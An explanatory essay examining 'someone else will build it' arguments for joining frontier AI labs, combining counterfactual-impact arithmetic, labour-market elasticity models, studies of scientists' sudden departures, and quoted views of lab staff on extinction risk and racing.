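# "Someone Else Will Build It": Replaceability and Inevitability Arguments for Joining Frontier AI Labs

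## What exactly do the two arguments claim, and who makes them?

Replaceability and inevitability arguments are reasons people give for helping to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) even though they think it may be catastrophic. The replaceability argument is that somebody else would take their job if they turned it down. The inevitability argument is that the technology is coming whatever they do. Neither argument is specific to AI. In 1973, for instance, the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a chemist who hesitates over a job in a weapons laboratory that a keener rival would otherwise take.

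In AI, the arguments come up mostly around frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People there mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when the journalist Derek Thompson wrote about the episode that week in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026).

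Someone who believes this and carries on needs a reason, and NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three that circulate in the industry. Some people think the benefits are worth the risk. Some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Others think a rival would build it anyway, so a responsible company had better get there first. If no other lab existed and no other engineer wanted the job, the first two reasons would still apply. The third would not, because it depends entirely on what other people would do. All replaceability and inevitability arguments share this dependence.

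### Counterfactual impact

The underlying idea is a subtraction. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened if they had not. For a job offer, that becomes:

impact of joining = value of the world with this person in the job − value of the world with the next person in it

The next person is whoever the lab would hire instead. "Value" covers everything that matters, including catastrophe. Because nobody knows the future, it has to be an expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

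The replaceability argument compares taking a job with what would happen if someone else took it, rather than with the job staying unfilled. Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain job at a lab does 10 units of harm (the numbers here are invented). If the job would otherwise stay unfilled, taking it adds 10 units of harm. If the lab would hire someone else the following week who would do the same harm, taking it adds none. If that person would cut corners and do 13, the engineer reduces the total harm by 3 units by taking the job, even though the job is still harmful.

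Real cases are less clean, since the lab may fail to find anybody suitable. Let h be the harm this engineer would do compared with an empty desk, r the probability that the lab fills the desk anyway, and d the extra harm that the replacement would do. If the engineer joins, the harm is h. If the engineer refuses, the expected harm is r × (h + d). So:

impact of joining = r × (h + d) − h = r × d − (1 − r) × h

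If h = 10 and the replacement would be exactly as careful as the engineer (d = 0), joining has zero impact when the lab is certain to fill the job. If the lab is only 90% likely to fill it (r = 0.9), the impact is −1, a tenth of the harm the engineer does. Joining is then better than declining if the replacement would be slightly worse (any d above about 1.1). At r = 0.5, the replacement would have to do twice as much harm as the engineer for joining to break even. Most of the disagreement over replaceability is about the values of r and d.

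The full definition compares the world if a person takes the job with the world if that person refuses it, so it includes two effects that the quick version of this calculation leaves out. First, taking the job frees the next person to go on with whatever they would otherwise have been doing, good or bad. Second, a refusal may influence other people, such as colleagues, journalists or legislators, regardless of who fills the job.

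### Four claims

"Someone else will build it" can mean any of four things, and speakers often pass from one to another within a sentence.

| Claim | In full | What follows for joining, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability claim | If this person turned the job down, someone equally good would do the same work | Joining does no harm |
| Less-careful-replacement claim, about a person | Whoever took the job instead would do it more dangerously | Joining does good |
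| Less-careful-replacement claim, about a company | If this company stopped or fell behind, a less careful one would take its place | Joining does good, if the new hire helps the company to stay ahead |
| Inevitability claim | Advanced AI will arrive whatever any one person, company or country does | Joining does no harm |

The right-hand column matters most. At most, the replaceability claim or the inevitability claim shows that joining makes no difference. That may be enough to answer an accusation, but it gives nobody a reason to choose a lab over a hospital or a school, so people who rely on it alone must be taking the job for some other reason, such as the pay or the interest of the work. The two less-careful-replacement claims are much stronger, because a person who believes them may conclude that refusing is the wrong choice. Without the words "less careful", either of them claims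 only that joining does no harm.

The replaceability claim holds only if the lab has other applicants about as able as the person who refuses, would hire the same number of people either way, and loses little from the delay. If an engineer's work does no harm because the next applicant would have done it anyway, the engineer can't take credit for the good it does either.

Someone who claims that a less careful person would otherwise take a particular job needs some evidence about that person, or at least about the pool of candidates. The job must also be one in which care matters, since a careful engineer and a careless one who carry out the same instructions from the same manager may produce much the same model. Finally, the person making the claim has to predict that they will still be careful after some years at the lab.

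For a company, the argument has more steps, and each can fail separately. Some rival must be close enough to take the lead, and that rival must be less careful. The company in front must at some point use its lead to be more cautious, rather than just keep it. Its own progress must not speed up the rival. The step from the company to the individual is easy to skip. The person joining must increase the company's lead more than the next applicant would have.

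That last step creates a conflict that people who combine the claims tend to miss. An engineer might reason that joining is harmless because the lab would have hired somebody just as good, and also that joining is good because the lab must stay ahead of a reckless competitor. But if the next applicant really is just as good, the lab stays exactly as far ahead without this engineer. Either claim might be true of a given job, but they cannot both support taking the same job, because the first depends on the engineer making no difference and the second on the engineer making some.

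The inevitability claim has a different weakness. Even if somebody is certain to build advanced AI eventually, when and how they do it may still be open, and both may matter a great deal. An engineer who brings superintelligence forward by a month may remove a month in which others could have worked on controlling it, even if it was coming anyway. "It is coming anyway" therefore implies "joining does no harm" only if the timing and manner are also fixed, or don't matter.

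The phrase "whatever anyone does" is also ambiguous. In the table's version, it refers to any one actor, so the claim is compatible with the view that everyone acting together could stop. Many lab employees seem to hold that view. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to control it. Thompson names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. It would be odd to sign such a letter while believing that no collective decision could change the pace. The stronger claim that even a joint agreement would fail is separate and would need much stronger evidence. Some people in the industry do rely on a version of it. NDTV reports a fear that companies or countries would secretly break a mutual agreement.

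### Who has made them, and in what words

The best-known statement comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. In spring 2023 he left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. He told The New York Times (2023), in an interview published on 1 May, that a part of him now regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Fortune (2023) reported the remark the same day, along with his worry that it is hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things.

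People often cite Hinton's remark as a defence of building AI, but on its face it is a weak one. He was looking back over his career and speaking as he left. He called the thought a normal excuse and offered it as a consolation, which is all that a no-harm claim can supply. It is also ambiguous between replaceability and inevitability, because the "somebody else" might be another scientist in the same post or the field as a whole. The difference matters because the field may well have reached the same result without him, but some years later.

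Elon Musk, who once called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later founded the AI company xAI, has used the inevitability claim to explain his decision to build AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes his remarks from June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that he thought the outcome would most likely be good, and that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it. The inevitability claim removes an objection to taking part but doesn't supply a reason to do so, and the reason Musk gave was a personal preference.

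Amodei has come closer to arguing for the claim. He has written that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce a halt. Yet in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. One way to reconcile these positions is to say that powerful AI is inevitable but to concede that its timing is not.

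The claim that other companies would be less careful appears most clearly in a September 2026 thread by Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models. Responding to Coxon in a personal capacity, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are in a race with "other, less responsible AI developers" who would abuse the technology or build it less safely.

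This testimony is useful because he is well placed to give it, but it has limits. He describes what he thinks other people believe and does not vouch for the belief. He names both money and the race without saying which matters more, and only the race is an argument about what others would do. He also reports that many staff "desperately want to slow down", which suggests that they see the race as a trap and would leave it if the others did. His own reason for staying is different, since he hopes his safety research will lower the chance of extinction.

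Anthropic has made the same claim as a company. Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes a company post of June 2026 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. The company wrote that slowing this process would be good, but that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". On 29 September Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the point more briefly, saying "You can't do safety from second place". Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, lists her line among the references for a podcast episode on the subject.

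Olson finds the logic circular and close to unfalsifiable. She mainly asks why a runaway burst of AI progress should make everyone safer just because it starts at the company that worries most. That is a fair challenge to the assumption that a company in the lead will be cautious, but not to the argument's other assumptions. A defender could answer that the leading company at least has the option to slow down.

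The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that OpenAI was founded to keep DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to keep OpenAI from winning, and xAI to keep Anthropic from winning. Those judgements could all be correct if each new lab were more careful than the one before it. But the older labs distrust the newer ones too. If every lab believes that all of its rivals are less careful, at most one lab is right, and an engineer choosing an employer has no obvious way to tell which. Coxon, for example, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for its reputation on safety, according to Thompson, before concluding that neither company was acting responsibly.

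Alberto illustrates the single-job version of the argument with a type of employee who would rather be doing anything else but goes to work believing that AI will kill everyone without them. This is a strong claim about their own importance, and it implies that their colleagues could not prevent the disaster without them.

Critics have also tried to reconstruct the ordinary engineer's reasoning. In *If Anyone Builds It*, an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if they stay away, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it instead. Joining brings a very large salary and perhaps a share in the winners' power and fame. On this reasoning, each individual is better off joining, and together they bring about a result that none of them wants. The argument combines the replaceability and inevitability claims, which leave room for money as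 the motive.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as hostile to the labs as anyone, think this explanation is overdone. They put more weight on optimism, familiarity with extreme risk, and a failure to feel what the numbers mean. They also suspect that some of the reasons came later. AI researchers now say that China will build it if they don't, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody said so when OpenAI began. They admit that this is a guess about other people's minds, and they are opponents of the labs. It still affects how to read every quotation above, because the reason someone gives a journalist or a worried parent may not be why they took the job.

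### What staff say when someone asks them

In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research, which studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI models, published video interviews with current and former lab employees on a site called frominside.ai. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a 29 September Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes the interviews as an attempt to reach the public directly. The speakers insisted that their fear of extinction was sincere, not a marketing device, and said that labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution.

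Palisade admits that its sample is small and lopsided. According to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and had so far released 12. It found people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. The 12 include no current Anthropic employees, although Anthropic is the lab that relies most on the less-careful claim. The only former one is Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director of Palisade Research itself. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind warned of the opposite bias, saying that viewers should be suspicious of what she says because a lab pays her.

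Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the clearest answer to why people stay. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that figure ridiculously high. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports, in Italian translation, that he said he would leave if he did not believe his work was directly reducing these risks, and that the companies will not stop building such systems just because he leaves.

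He makes a different argument in each of these two sentences. In the main one, he appeals to the good that his own work does, which assumes that he is not replaceable. If another researcher of equal skill would do the same safety work in his absence, then his being in the job does not reduce risk, even though the work does. The added sentence about the companies carrying on is a replaceability premise, which he needs to answer the charge that his presence keeps a dangerous enterprise going.

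The combined position is coherent if people who do safety work are harder to replace than a lab's other staff. Safety work aims to make AI models controllable or to limit the harm they can do, while capabilities work mainly makes them more powerful. A person might reasonably believe that a lab has many applicants for capabilities jobs but few good ones for safety research. That belief can be checked, and it doesn't justify the choice of the much larger number of people who join to work on capabilities.

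Marks gives the same kind of reason for being at Anthropic, minus the premise about the company carrying on. So the two people who explain most plainly why they stay both do safety work, and neither rests his case on "someone else would do it". *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also explains a move to a job close to safety, in his case helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. It would be a mistake to generalise from them to the engineers who make models larger and faster, who have less reason to volunteer for an interview with a group that thinks they should stop. Capabilities staff probably rely on replaceability more than safety staff do, since they have no direct benefit to point to. If so, Palisade's sample will understate how common that argument is.

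Another interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the odds of human extinction at about 50%, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is "a pure coordination problem". He thinks they could stop on their own. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in his video that the labs are racing one another "kind of blindfolded". He sees a hazard in the same competition that Anthropic cites as a reason to stay ahead.

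Interviews cannot show how often engineers give the "someone else will" reason, and the prominent surveys of the field measure something else. The largest is the AI Impacts survey of researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that it had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics with no company affiliation, and that more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. SMARTmania reports a mean answer of 18% and a median of 10% to that question, and says about a tenth of the people contacted took part. The answers show how much danger researchers see rather than why they took their jobs, and most respondents did not work at a frontier lab.

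A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, comes closer to the right population because it questioned employees at frontier developers. Most of them did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The survey was about reporting misconduct, so it gives no count of motives either. It does suggest that lab staff will answer questions from outsiders if approached properly.

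The writer Jasmine Sun has instead had off-the-record conversations at the parties and conferences of the San Francisco AI scene. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes meeting someone who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans do. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but the encounter shows that some people are untroubled by the outcome that the replaceability argument is meant to excuse. People may well be franker off the record than on camera, but nobody else can check or count these conversations.

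Even a good survey would record only the reasons people are willing to give. An engineer on a six- or seven-figure salary has a financial interest in finding the replaceability argument convincing. The salary is also some evidence against the argument, since a company has little reason to pay that much if plenty of equally good applicants would do the job for less.

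## If one researcher turns down the job, how much of the work still gets done?

Suppose a lab has 400 good applicants and a budget for 50 researchers. If one of its first 50 choices says no, the lab offers the job to the next person on the list, and within a few weeks it has 50 researchers again. Now suppose a different lab hires everyone who clears a certain standard and never finds enough of them. If one of those people says no, the lab ends up with one researcher fewer, because everyone else who is good enough already has an offer.

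The two labs differ in how much the workforce grows when one more person joins, after subtracting anyone who loses a place as a result. Economists might call this the net addition. It is zero at the first lab and one at the second. It equals 1 − r, where r is the probability that the lab fills a refused job anyway, so an engineer who wants to know how much a refusal would slow the work has to estimate r.

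Both kinds of hiring exist outside AI. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gave examples in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a 2014 article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The UK has a nearly fixed number of training posts for doctors and barristers, so he put the net addition there near zero. The charity evaluator GiveWell had openly said that it struggled to find people who met its criteria, so he put its net addition close to one. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the blogger Ben Kuhn calls the second kind threshold hiring, citing the trading firm Jane Street.

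### Between the two extremes

Most employers fall somewhere in the middle. When one more person enters a field, pay drops very slightly, so employers hire more staff and some people already in the field leave. Economists measure each response with an elasticity. The elasticity of labour demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers expand their staff when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage of workers who leave the field when pay falls by 1%.

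Let L be the number of people in the field, and let x be the small fraction by which pay falls when a newcomer arrives. Employers then want e_d × L × x more staff, while e_s × L × x of the existing workers leave. Pay stops falling when the number of extra jobs equals the number of extra people, which is the newcomer minus the leavers:

e_d × L × x = 1 − e_s × L × x

Rearranging gives L × x = 1 / (e_d + e_s). The number of extra jobs is e_d times that, so:

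net addition = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

In a field of 1,000 researchers where the elasticity of demand (e_d) is 2 and the elasticity of supply (e_s) is 0.5, one more entrant lowers pay by 0.04%. Employers respond by creating 0.8 of a job, and 0.2 of a person leaves. In this case, employers readily expand when pay falls, and researchers have few other jobs they would rather do. If e_d is 0.2 and e_s is 1.8, pay falls by 0.05%, employers create only 0.1 of a job, and 0.9 of a person leaves. These fractions are averages over many such decisions.

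The two labs at the start are limiting cases of the same formula, with e_d zero for fixed posts and infinite for strict threshold hiring. If the two elasticities are equal, the answer is a half. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who reached these results with supply and demand diagrams, guessed that banking and consulting fall below a half because their workers can easily move to other industries. He put charities between a half and one because many of their staff badly want to work for a charity.

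No lab would notice a 0.04% change in pay, but that doesn't make the average effect zero. A lab may ignore nine extra applicants and then open a new team of eight when the tenth arrives. Nobody knows in advance which applicant will be the tenth, so each should expect to add 0.8 of a job on average.

The right elasticities are much harder to find. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how readily nurses move to or from an individual hospital when its pay changes. One estimated an elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other estimated 0.1. If e_d were 1, the net addition would be between about 0.2 and 0.9, which is nearly the whole range that people in this debate disagree over. AI researchers would be harder to study than nurses, since their pay and numbers have changed so fast.

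The answer also depends on whether one lab or all frontier labs are counted. An engineer who turns down OpenAI and joins Google DeepMind is still working on frontier AI. For someone who objects to the technology, the relevant figure is how many workers one hire adds, on net, to all frontier labs combined, and it applies only if they refuse to work at any of them.

Even when firms hire everyone who meets a threshold, other hires may partly offset one person's refusal. Kuhn treats these firms' demand for talent as infinitely elastic. A commenter on his post, who signed as Paul, replied that somebody had to set the threshold. If more good people enter a field, each is worth a little less to employers, who gradually raise the bar, and they lower it if people leave. A recruiter sees a fixed standard and unfilled jobs at any given moment, but over a few years the standard moves and offsets part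 of each person's decision. That seems right for finance. In frontier AI, the bar would probably rise when a lab had too little computing power to keep more researchers busy.

### The second choice, and where they would have gone

Counting how many people do the work leaves out how good they are at it. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next applicant would have saved nine, so Sophie adds one. This assumes the charity would certainly have filled the job. If the chance of that were 90%, the expected loss from her refusal would be 10 − 0.9 × 9, or 1.9 lives a week. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be 8.2.

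A lab that hires well usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. That is a reason to accept if the work is good and to decline if it is harmful, because the second choice would do it less well. The second choice might also be less careful, which is a separate matter. The gap between the two depends on the job. With hundreds of strong applicants and a noisy interview process, the choice among the top few may be close to random.

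*Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a master's thesis by Todd (2012), criticises the simple comparison between a person and their replacement for ignoring what Todd calls the Iteration Effect. The replacement leaves some other job, which a third person fills, and so on down a chain. If an engineer joins a lab and the runner-up goes to a rival lab, frontier AI gains a full extra researcher, but if the runner-up goes to a bank instead, it gains very little. An engineer who turns the lab down also sets off a chain, because the nonprofit or university job they take would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

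### Early enthusiasm and later doubts

The idea spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. It was first applied there to high-paying careers, not AI. 80,000 Hours was encouraging some people to earn a lot and give much of it away, and critics pointed out that several of the best-paid careers were harmful. An early 80,000 Hours post, *The replaceability effect*, considers someone who thinks banking does harm but wants to become a banker and donate half the salary. The post argues that if that person stays away, "Someone else gets the job", and that the knock-on effects are small because banking is so competitive. It still warns that some harm remains, and that nobody should take such a job without expecting to do something pretty good with it.

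MacAskill took the argument into academic philosophy with the example of Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. Since others want the job, she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement, which he thinks is unlikely. In a footnote he concedes that replacement can be considerably more complex in practice, but says this does not affect the philosophical point. But the complexity matters for practical advice, because if Sophie's refusal would leave the company with 0.1 fewer engineers, her joining adds a tenth of an engineer's emissions.

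Kuhn attacked the argument on practical grounds. Besides threshold hiring, he pointed out that in the economists' simplest model, an extra applicant doesn't simply displace another. He also thought hiring was so opaque that outsiders could rarely work out what would have happened otherwise. He concluded that people should apply the argument cautiously and never use it as a general answer to objections about harmful work.

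Paul accepted much of this, and thought that many, perhaps most, uses of the argument by effective altruists made their analysis worse. But he rejected the point about opacity. He argued that not knowing what a refusal would do is no reason to assume it removes exactly one worker, and he would fall back on the elasticities instead. This is a fair reply, but it helps only if somebody has a rough idea of how large the elasticities are.

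Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, answered in the same comments that the organisation had never claimed that a person's net impact in a harmful job is zero, only that the true impact is usually smaller than it looks. He put the net addition in an ordinary job market at between 0.2 and 0.8. But in July 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he admitted that 80,000 Hours had at times suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

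He now gave more weight to the chance that a skilled post would stay empty, and to the gap between the first- and second-choice candidates. He wrote that even a 50% reduction leaves half of a lot of harm. He apologised, partly because he feared that the argument had put people off good jobs by persuading them that somebody else would do the work equally well. His arithmetic had not changed since the early posts, but he no longer rounded the answer down to zero.

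80,000 Hours has since applied the point to frontier labs in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024). It considers the claim that taking a harmful job makes no difference because so many people apply. It finds this argument fairly weak because the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor, and that many people would think it wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would do it.

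The same page quotes an anonymous adviser who gives another reason not to worry. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the field. This calculation ignores replacement. It counts the newcomer as one extra researcher and relies on the field being large. But it also assumes that all 6,000 are equally productive, and most of them will never help to train a frontier model. A good researcher at a leading lab would be a larger share of the people who do. 80,000 Hours is itself wary of the reasoning, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

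### What the pay offers show

Pay at the top of the field jumped in 2025, after that update. In June Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Weeks later The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, then roughly doubled the offer after he turned it down.

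Offers this large are much stronger evidence than ordinary lab salaries against the crudest form of replaceability, at least for a few dozen people. They are weaker evidence about how much work would still get done, because pay reflects the dollar value of the difference between two candidates, and a tiny difference can be worth a lot. To use invented figures, if a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and its favourite candidate would make that spending 1% more productive than the runner-up would, the favourite is worth about $100 million a year more, even though the runner-up would still get about 99% of the results.

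However, someone who fears the technology can't take much comfort from the 99%. If the whole project is dangerous enough, speeding it up by 1% may do serious harm, for the same reason that a 1% speedup is worth so much to the company.

A high salary also does not show by itself that supply is inelastic, which depends on how many more qualified people appear when pay rises. If labs multiply their offers and still cannot fill their posts, e_s is small, and the net addition is close to one unless e_d is small as well. 80,000 Hours infers roughly this situation from high pay and fast hiring together. It may not last, because high pay draws students into machine learning. A refusal that leaves a gap this year may leave a much smaller one in ten years. An engineer who expects superintelligence within a few years should care mainly about this year's gap.

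Meta was also bidding for people who already worked at other labs. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, a different lab gets the work, but the number of frontier researchers stays the same. And offers to stars are little evidence about the ordinary engineers who make up most of the workforce, for whom a lab may well have a long list of candidates.

### Scientists who disappeared

Pay offers reflect employers' guesses about how much they would miss a researcher. Economists have also studied what happened after scientists died suddenly or were dismissed for political reasons. These cases are useful because the losses had nothing to do with how the research was going, whereas a researcher who resigns may be leaving a project that was already in trouble.

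Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They followed these stars' collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools, a total of 5,267 star-collaborator pairs. They compared these collaborators with others of similar career age and prior publication record whose stars had not died. The difference between the two groups after the death gave their estimate of its effect.

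After a star died, collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Each star had 47 of these collaborators on average, so the total loss was roughly the output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own work. Azoulay and colleagues found the sharpest declines among collaborators working on topics similar to the star's, which suggests they had lost a source of ideas that nobody else supplied. Lost influence over grants does not seem to explain the fall, because collaborators whose star was well connected to the main funding agency did not suffer more than others. A gap in the team's skills was not enough to explain it either, because close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than others.

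This makes the star look hard to replace, but it covers only the people around the star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, again with matched controls. Collaborators published less in the star's area. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more (8.6% more on average in the working paper), and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many came from other fields and drew on different literature. They seem to have stayed out while the star was alive because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

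The specific programme suffered while the field went on, partly in new directions. For someone deciding whether to refuse a job, it matters a lot which of the two they want to slow down. If frontier AI behaved like biomedicine, a famous researcher's departure could even make room for newcomers with better ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to "big science", where research needs so much specialised equipment that a handful of teams dominate. Frontier AI fits that description well, since an outsider with a good idea about training very large models needs a lab's computers, while one with a good idea about a protein can apply for a grant.

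In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study the people and departments that remained. His paper *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at those universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department, even very good ones, made the remaining scientists less productive.

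That appears to contradict the 5 to 8% fall among the dead stars' collaborators, but Waldinger measured the effect of local colleagues, while Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of co-authors, wherever they worked. Azoulay's team concluded that closeness of ideas mattered more than physical closeness. A lab that loses a researcher may therefore lose little output from the rest of the office but a good deal from the few people who worked on the same problem.

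The departments as a whole did not recover from the dismissals. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of a department's scientific talent cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. An LSE summary of the paper says losing star scientists did particular damage. It also cautions that the finding may not apply today, because science now depends much more on expensive equipment.

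The dismissals are better evidence about many people leaving at once than about one person's refusal. Departments all over Germany lost staff in the same years, so they were looking for replacements in a pool that had just shrunk. One person who turns down a frontier lab barely shrinks the pool it hires from. If a tenth of the field refused, each lab would face something closer to the German situation, and the net addition calculated for one person would understate how much work each refusal left undone.

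Both sets of studies have other limitations. The people who died were in roughly the top 5% of their profession, so the findings are weak evidence about a typical engineer. A dead scientist's ideas are also lost, whereas a researcher who declines a job at one lab may publish the same ideas from a university or take them to a competitor.

### If AI does the research

All of this assumes that the next candidate is a person. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the work will soon get done even if they turn down the job.

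The index is limited evidence for that. Humans supervised the quarter of the research that Claude led, so that work still involved people. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has no independent check on whether those models judge such work as an experienced researcher would. The index is also one company's account of itself, and a share of the work may not equal a share of the progress.

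Even if the figures are right, their effect on replaceability depends on whether AI agents replace researchers or make each of them more productive. If agents can do exactly what the engineer would have done, the lab only has to pay to run more of them when the engineer refuses. The elasticity formula is misleading in this case. When a company can easily swap machines for people, its demand for people is very elastic, because a small fall in pay makes people the cheaper option. The formula then gives a net addition close to one. The extra person does add to the headcount, but mostly takes over work that a machine would have done. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had warned that an industry's output is what ultimately matters, and that the number of people employed is only a rough measure of it.

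If the agents still need people to choose problems, check results and catch mistakes, the effect is the opposite. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who each supervise ten agents, with nobody to spare. If one researcher leaves and the lab cannot replace them, ten agents also stand idle. The lab still loses only a thousandth of its work, but the absolute loss is larger because the agents have greatly increased the total. People with the judgment to supervise many agents may also be scarcer than people who can write good code, which would widen the gap between the lab's first and second choices for the job.

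AI agents have probably made engineers whose work consists of well-specified coding tasks easier to replace, and researchers who decide what the agents should try next harder to replace. If agents eventually need no supervision, one person's refusal will no longer delay the work. The 26% figure is for supervised work, so it does not show that any lab has reached that point.

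## Would the person who took the job instead be less careful?

An engineer who knows that a lab would hire someone else for the job still doesn't know who that would be. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), an essay against joining, wrote that if safety-minded people stay away, the labs will hire people who are on average less skilled and less motivated towards safety. The commenter thought this probably made it right to take even capabilities jobs.

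The claim holds only if the next candidate cares less about risk, the job leaves room for that difference to affect what the lab does, and the careful person stays careful after joining and keeps the job.

### Who is next in line

Nobody seems to have published data on how the people who accept lab jobs differ from the runners-up, so the evidence is indirect. Between about 38% and 51% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so the runner-up may well be worried too. Fewer people act on the worry. Jasmine Wang, then a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that the signatories of July's letter on pacing AI made up 8 to 10% of all frontier-lab employees, as the newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On that figure, if an engineer who signed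 turned down a job, the person hired instead would usually be someone who hadn't signed, though signing a letter is a poor measure of how carefully someone works.

The difference in care between a hire and their replacement probably depends on the type of job. People who apply to do safety research have mostly chosen it because they worry about risk, so the runner-up for a safety post is likely to be about as worried as the person hired. Capabilities jobs, which involve making models larger or faster, also attract people who want the pay or enjoy the problem, so a less careful replacement is more likely there.

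### How much room the job leaves

Capabilities work is also where one person's caution changes least. An engineer who makes training code run faster speeds up the lab whether or not they worry about the result. If the lab is 90% likely to fill the post anyway, joining reduces expected harm only if the replacement would do more than about 11% more harm than the applicant, and carelessness may not add that much. If the lab is 99% likely to fill it, the threshold falls to about 1%. So the claim supports taking a capabilities job only if the lab is nearly certain to find somebody else, which is doubtful for the strongest candidates.

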